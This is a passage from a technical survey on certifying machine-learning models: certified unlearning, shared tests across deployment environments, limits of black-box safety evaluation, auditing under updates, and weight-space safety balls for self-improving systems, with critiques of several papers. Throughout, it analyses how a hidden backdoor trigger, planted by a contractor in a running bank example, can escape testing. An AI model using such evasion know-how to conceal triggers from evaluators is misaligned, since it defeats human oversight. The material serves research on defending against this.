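In the earlier examples with a smooth loss, repair took about 2.4 passes from a close model and 25 from one the contractor had dragged far away, compared with 11.5 for retraining. The bank doesn't have to know in advance which case it is in. It can alternate between descending from the old model and descending from zero, and stop when either run passes the gradient test. This takes at most twice as long as the faster run, or about 4.8 passes for the close model and 23 for the distant one. (If the loss curves more sharply in some directions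 than in others, the gradient overstates the distance and both runs take a little longer.)

The certificate covers the repaired model but not the time the repair took. Someone who can time the repair may learn how much the forgotten records had affected the model, which is a problem if they were deleted for privacy.

Other methods get the distance from a formula. Regehr and colleagues use a bound that holds for every deletion of up to a given number of records. For training on small batches of data, Chien and colleagues found that larger batches increase the savings over retraining. *Descend or Rewind?* (2025) certifies both continuing from the old model and rewinding to an earlier point in training. Rewinding always takes less computation than retraining, but continuing has tighter bounds for strongly convex losses. These formulas take almost no computation to evaluate, but they assume that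 the model came from the stated training procedure, so unlike the gradient test, they don't protect a bank whose contractor may have edited the weights.

Neural networks have no equivalent of the gradient test. Their losses have many low points, and a network with a backdoor can be at one of them, with a gradient close to zero. Dolgova and Stich had to use pairs of training runs to estimate the distance. For a single deletion, that takes far more work than retraining. The bank's engineers could run the repair until accuracy on held-out records reaches 95%, but the contractor's model is already that accurate, so the repair would stop before its first step.

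For some kinds of closeness, measuring is provably as hard as learning. Suppose "close" means that the model agrees with some linear rule on 99% of inputs from an unknown distribution. Measuring closeness from samples is then halfspace testing, which takes as many samples as learning the rule, up to a constant factor. If "close" means that the model gives no unsafe answers, measuring it takes nearly N queries.

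Knowing the distance exactly may not be enough either. In the earlier voting example, the old model is equally far from the right answer in both cases, so the bank could know the distance from the start. It would still have to sample as many votes as retraining would to find out which way to move the model.

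## One certificate for many deployments and later updates

The guarantees so far assume either one known input distribution or none at all. The bank is usually in between, because it knows roughly what each of its ten branches handles. It wants one test to cover them all, and it will keep changing the model's weights after the test.

### One test for ten branches

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, consider m known input distributions, which they call environments. An evaluator who can only query the model has to estimate its average error in every environment to within η. (In this section η is the estimation error.)

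A single environment takes on the order of 1/η² samples, and m environments with nothing in common take on the order of m/η². In the proof, each environment consists of one input, which the model answers wrongly with a probability slightly above or slightly below one half. Querying one input gives no information about the others, so each needs its own 1/η² queries. Wu and colleagues add that finding only the highest error rate is no easier, because any of the environments could be the worst.

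If the environments overlap, one set of samples can serve them all. Suppose the evaluator draws inputs from a distribution q but wants the error rate under p. It counts each error p(z)/q(z) times, where z is the input. The average is then right, because

Σ q(z) × (p(z)/q(z)) × error(z) = Σ p(z) × error(z).

The evaluator can reweight the same samples for every environment, but large weights make the estimate noisy. If an input is 100 times as common under p as under q, a single draw of it counts 100 times. The average squared weight measures this noise and equals 1 + χ²(p‖q), where

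χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) × (p(z)/q(z) − 1)².

The *χ²-radius* R of a family of environments is the largest of these values when q is chosen to make that largest value as small as possible. Wu and colleagues prove that on the order of (1 + R) × ln(m/β)/η² samples are enough for all m environments.

Suppose first that the ten branches handle entirely different transfers. The best q gives each branch a tenth of the draws. A branch's own transfers then have a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 0, so the average squared weight is 10 and R = 9.

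Now suppose that 90% of every branch's transfers come from a common pool and 10% are of a kind only that branch handles. Mixing the branches equally gives an average squared weight of 1.9. The best q draws 74% from the pool and 2.6% from each branch's own kind, which lowers the average to 1.48. The table shows the number of samples needed for η = 1%, leaving out constants and the logarithm.

| Ten branches | 1 + R | Separate tests | Shared test |
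|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 90% in common | 1.48 | 100,000 | 14,800 |

The shared test measures the common pool once. It can measure each branch's own transfers less precisely because they make up only a tenth of the total.

The number of environments, m, still matters, but not much. With β = 5% and the same radius, going from ten environments to a million roughly triples the number of samples needed. Wu and colleagues show that some dependence on ln m is unavoidable.

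They also prove that an evaluator who draws from q needs on the order of (1 + R)/η² samples, provided that no environment makes rare inputs vastly more common than q does. Without this condition, χ² can overstate how many samples are needed. Suppose 0.1% of a branch's transfers are of a kind that q produces once in a billion draws. Each has a weight of a million, so together they add about 1,000 to χ². But an evaluator with a tolerance of 1% could ignore them and be wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points.

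Some infinite families can also be tested with a manageable number of samples. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If an untested branch is within half a percentage point of a tested one by this measure, the model's error rates on the two differ by at most half a point. Wu and colleagues therefore cover an infinite family with a finite number of distributions and test those. For example, suppose each of n facts is a warning sign independently, with the same unknown probability. Covering every value of that probability takes on the order of √n times as many samples as testing one distribution, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and √n is about 6 for forty facts.

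This kind of neighbourhood helps little with rare failures. If the model errs on one transfer in a million at head office, its error rate at a branch half a percentage point away could be just over 0.5%, or 5,000 times higher. If the family contains every distribution, it includes, for each input, one that produces only that input. Then R = N − 1, and the shared test takes at least as many queries as an exhaustive check.

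### When the evaluator doesn't know how people will use the model

Reweighting requires the evaluator to know what each branch handles. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) assumes that the evaluator sees only the model's answers, not its weights, and has no access to the deployment distribution. The model may have a hidden trigger, and behaves exactly like a safe model on all other inputs. Trigger inputs make up at most a share t of the test data and at least a share u of the inputs in deployment. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow but driven only in a snowy region.

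Suppose the evaluator draws k test inputs at random and estimates the average loss in deployment. Whatever method it uses, its average error on either the safe or the unsafe model is at least

(uL/4) × (1 − t)ᵏ,

where L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others.

The backdoor in the bank's table fits this description. Transfers with all three warning signs are 0.1% of the total at head office and 20% at one branch, and L is 1. With a sample of 100 transfers from head office, the bound is about 4.5 percentage points, because about 90% of samples of this size contain no trigger, and the evaluator then can't tell whether the error rate at the branch is 0% or 20%. The best compromise is to report about 9.5%, which is off by about 9.5 points on average for either model, so the bound is roughly half the true minimum.

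With 3,000 samples, the chance of missing the trigger falls to 5% and the bound to 0.25 points. But this assumes that an evaluator who finds the fault also knows that it affects a fifth of the branch's transfers, and in practice the evaluator may know only that the fault exists. If the bank knows the branch's distribution, it can reweight the head-office samples. The average squared weight is 0.2²/0.001 + 0.8²/0.999, or about 41, so reweighting could take about 41 times as many samples as testing at the branch.

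For an evaluator who chooses each query after seeing earlier answers, Srivastava proves a lower bound of

(tL/4) × (1 − kt).

With the same numbers this is about 0.02 percentage points, 200 times smaller than the bound for random samples. The proof scatters the triggers at random over all inputs, so no query is more likely than another to hit one. But such triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The theorem therefore doesn't show that well-chosen queries, such as testing a car in snow, would fail to find behaviour that is common in use.

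Srivastava notes that the gap can be larger only if deployment involves information the evaluator lacks. The bank's contractor has such information. Suppose his backdoor approves transfers that match one secret pattern of forty facts, which queries are very unlikely to find, and he makes a fifth of a branch's transfers match it. The same argument then gives a bound that depends on u, and the bank again can't tell 0% from 20%.

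### Auditing a model while its owner changes it

An audit can take months, and the owner may want to replace the model before the audit ends. One earlier method requires the owner to keep the model's answers the same on a set of audit inputs. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that those answers almost determine the whole model, so the owner can hardly change it.

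In their version, the owner tells the auditor which class of models it might switch to. The auditor estimates some property of the current model and names replacements that would preserve that property. In a *weak* audit the auditor names one such replacement, and in a *strong* audit the auditor names all of them. They mainly study statistical parity, the difference between the rates at which a model approves two groups of people.

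The number of samples in a weak audit of a finite list of candidates grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and β = 5%, Ajarra and Basu's formula gives about 37,000 samples for one candidate and 86,000 for a thousand. For infinite classes they introduce the *SP dimension*, which resembles the VC dimension but treats labellings as the same if they discriminate between the groups in the same way. They conclude that the number of samples needed is of order SP dimension/η², ignoring logarithmic factors. They also conclude that the SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension and that no auditor can handle a class with infinite VC dimension.

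One step in the argument is wrong in general. The claim is that if a class has VC dimension V, any V points it can label in every way must include members of both groups. Suppose the models draw straight lines on a chart of age and income, and the groups are people under 30 and everyone else. Lines in the plane have V = 3, and they can label three people in every way even when all three are under 30. It is therefore unclear how much easier an audit is than learning.

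The auditor can also measure a candidate's parity on customer records without querying the current model, because that parity depends only on the candidate's own answers. Only the current model's parity requires queries, on the order of 1/η². A more flexible class of replacements therefore requires more records but not more queries. The audit covers only parity, so a replacement with the same parity could still contain a new backdoor.

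### Proving a whole region of weights safe

*Incremental verification* reuses an old proof when the model changes. An early example is *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which changes a model and its proof together. One of its updates replaces unknown parameters in both with measured values. However, its models describe a system's dynamics and are not neural networks.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) certify a region of a neural network's weight space in advance and keep all later updates inside it.

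1. Give each weight an interval that contains its current value.
2. For each record in a test set, push the intervals through the network to get a range of possible outputs.
3. Count the record as an error if any output in that range would be wrong.
4. Make the intervals as large as possible while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit.
5. After any later update, move each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

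Certifying a region takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model once on the test set. The guarantee holds for any training method and any new data, even data prepared by the contractor. It doesn't ensure that the model will learn the new task well, since a model that is never updated would also satisfy it.

The test set is a sample, so the limit needs a margin. With 10,000 records and β = 5%, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so the error rate in step 3 must be below 3.8% to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. Step 3 already assumes the worst weights for each record, so this average covers every model in the region. The records must be different from those used to choose the intervals, because otherwise the intervals may fit the sample by chance.

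If the model learns several tasks in turn, each task has its own region, and the weights must stay where all the regions overlap. This overlap shrinks as the model learns more tasks.

Adding layers also leaves less room for each weight to change. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2, and the output must stay above 5. If the weight can fall by 5%, the lowest output is 5.7. A second layer with a weight of 1 that can fall by 10% lowers this to 5.13, and a third layer like the second lowers it to about 4.6, which is below the limit. In larger networks, the calculated ranges are also wider than the real ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may end up effectively frozen. In their tests on CIFAR-10, they updated only the final layer after the first task.

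### A ball around a checked model

A simpler region is a ball, which contains all weights within some distance of a checked model. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) uses a ball to decide which updates to allow in systems that repeatedly change their own weights. Suppose the checked model stays a margin M away from failure, and its behaviour changes by at most K for each unit of distance in the weights. Then every model within a distance r = M/K of the checked model is safe on the situations the developer checked.

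In one experiment in Scrivens (2026), *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, a controller with 240 weights steers a simulated robot around obstacles. M is 0.326 and K is about 44.6, so the ball's radius r is about 0.0073. Checking whether new weights are inside the ball takes 0.01 milliseconds, while rerunning the simulations takes 410.

This part of the argument is sound if K is an upper limit throughout the ball, but two of the larger conclusions don't follow. Scrivens proves that the ball gives "unbounded utility", but measures utility by the expected number of changes the gate accepts. The ball never moves, so the system can't improve beyond the best model inside it, however many changes the gate accepts.

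Scrivens also argues that classifiers can't do what the ball does. The theorem assumes that any region containing safe changes with positive probability also contains unsafe ones. That may well be true for a gate that receives only a rough summary of the weights. It is false in the space of weights, because the ball contains only safe models. The ball is itself a classifier that accepts short distances and rejects long ones. The theorem therefore limits gates that receive too little information, whether or not they use proofs.

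### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Scrivens calculates that 2 to 12 steps of fine-tuning fit inside the ball for four transformer designs. The largest design, which has 28 layers, gets 2.3 steps. The derivation multiplies each layer's sensitivity by the amount that later layers can amplify a change, but the final formula and the table omit this factor. If each later layer could double a change, the permitted change to the first of 28 layers would be 134 million times smaller. Because of this omission, the paper doesn't establish that even one step fits.

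For the small robot controllers, Scrivens reports radii from analytical bounds on K that shrink from 0.009 for 84 weights to 0.00003 for 17,408. Estimating K from trial changes gives a radius over 700 times larger for the biggest controller. Even the larger radii are small compared with ordinary changes. In the first experiment, adding random noise of 0.01 to each of the 240 weights moves the model about 0.155, or 21 times the radius. The gate would accept fewer than one in a million such changes.

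The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, by training only 1.26 million added weights. Over 200 steps these weights moved 234 times the ball's radius, so one ball covered less than half a percent of the distance. Whenever a step left the ball, the developer had to test the model again and centre a new ball on it. This happened 42 times, about four fifths fewer tests than testing after every step.

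Those balls did not guarantee safety. Scrivens only estimated K, and used the share of test prompts the model passed as the margin. This share can drop suddenly after a tiny change in the weights, so dividing it by K doesn't give a safe radius. The model passed every check in the first test, which used 10 prompts. With 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks and was unsafe at the end. Either the run kept a model that had failed its test, or a model inside a supposedly safe ball was unsafe.

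A similar experiment on GPT-2, a much smaller language model, estimated K by moving 147,456 weights in 100 random directions. If the model is sensitive in only one direction, a typical random move has 1/384 of its length in that direction. Scrivens multiplied the estimate by five to be safe, but that wouldn't make up for this. An adversary who can read the weights could look for the sensitive direction.

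The certificate doesn't cover a model outside the ball, so that model needs its own test, though it may still be safe. In the GPT-2 experiment, 92 of 100 random changes outside the ball still met the safety limit. The new ball may also be smaller. In one run with a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles, the radius fell from 0.084 to 0.005 over ten balls, as better performance brought the arm closer to the obstacles. In another run, the gate accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks, which would have been impossible with correct values of M and K.

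Repairs change the weights too, and noisy fine-tuning is likely to move them well beyond these radii. If the bank plans both a repair and a certificate of this kind, it should do the repair first.
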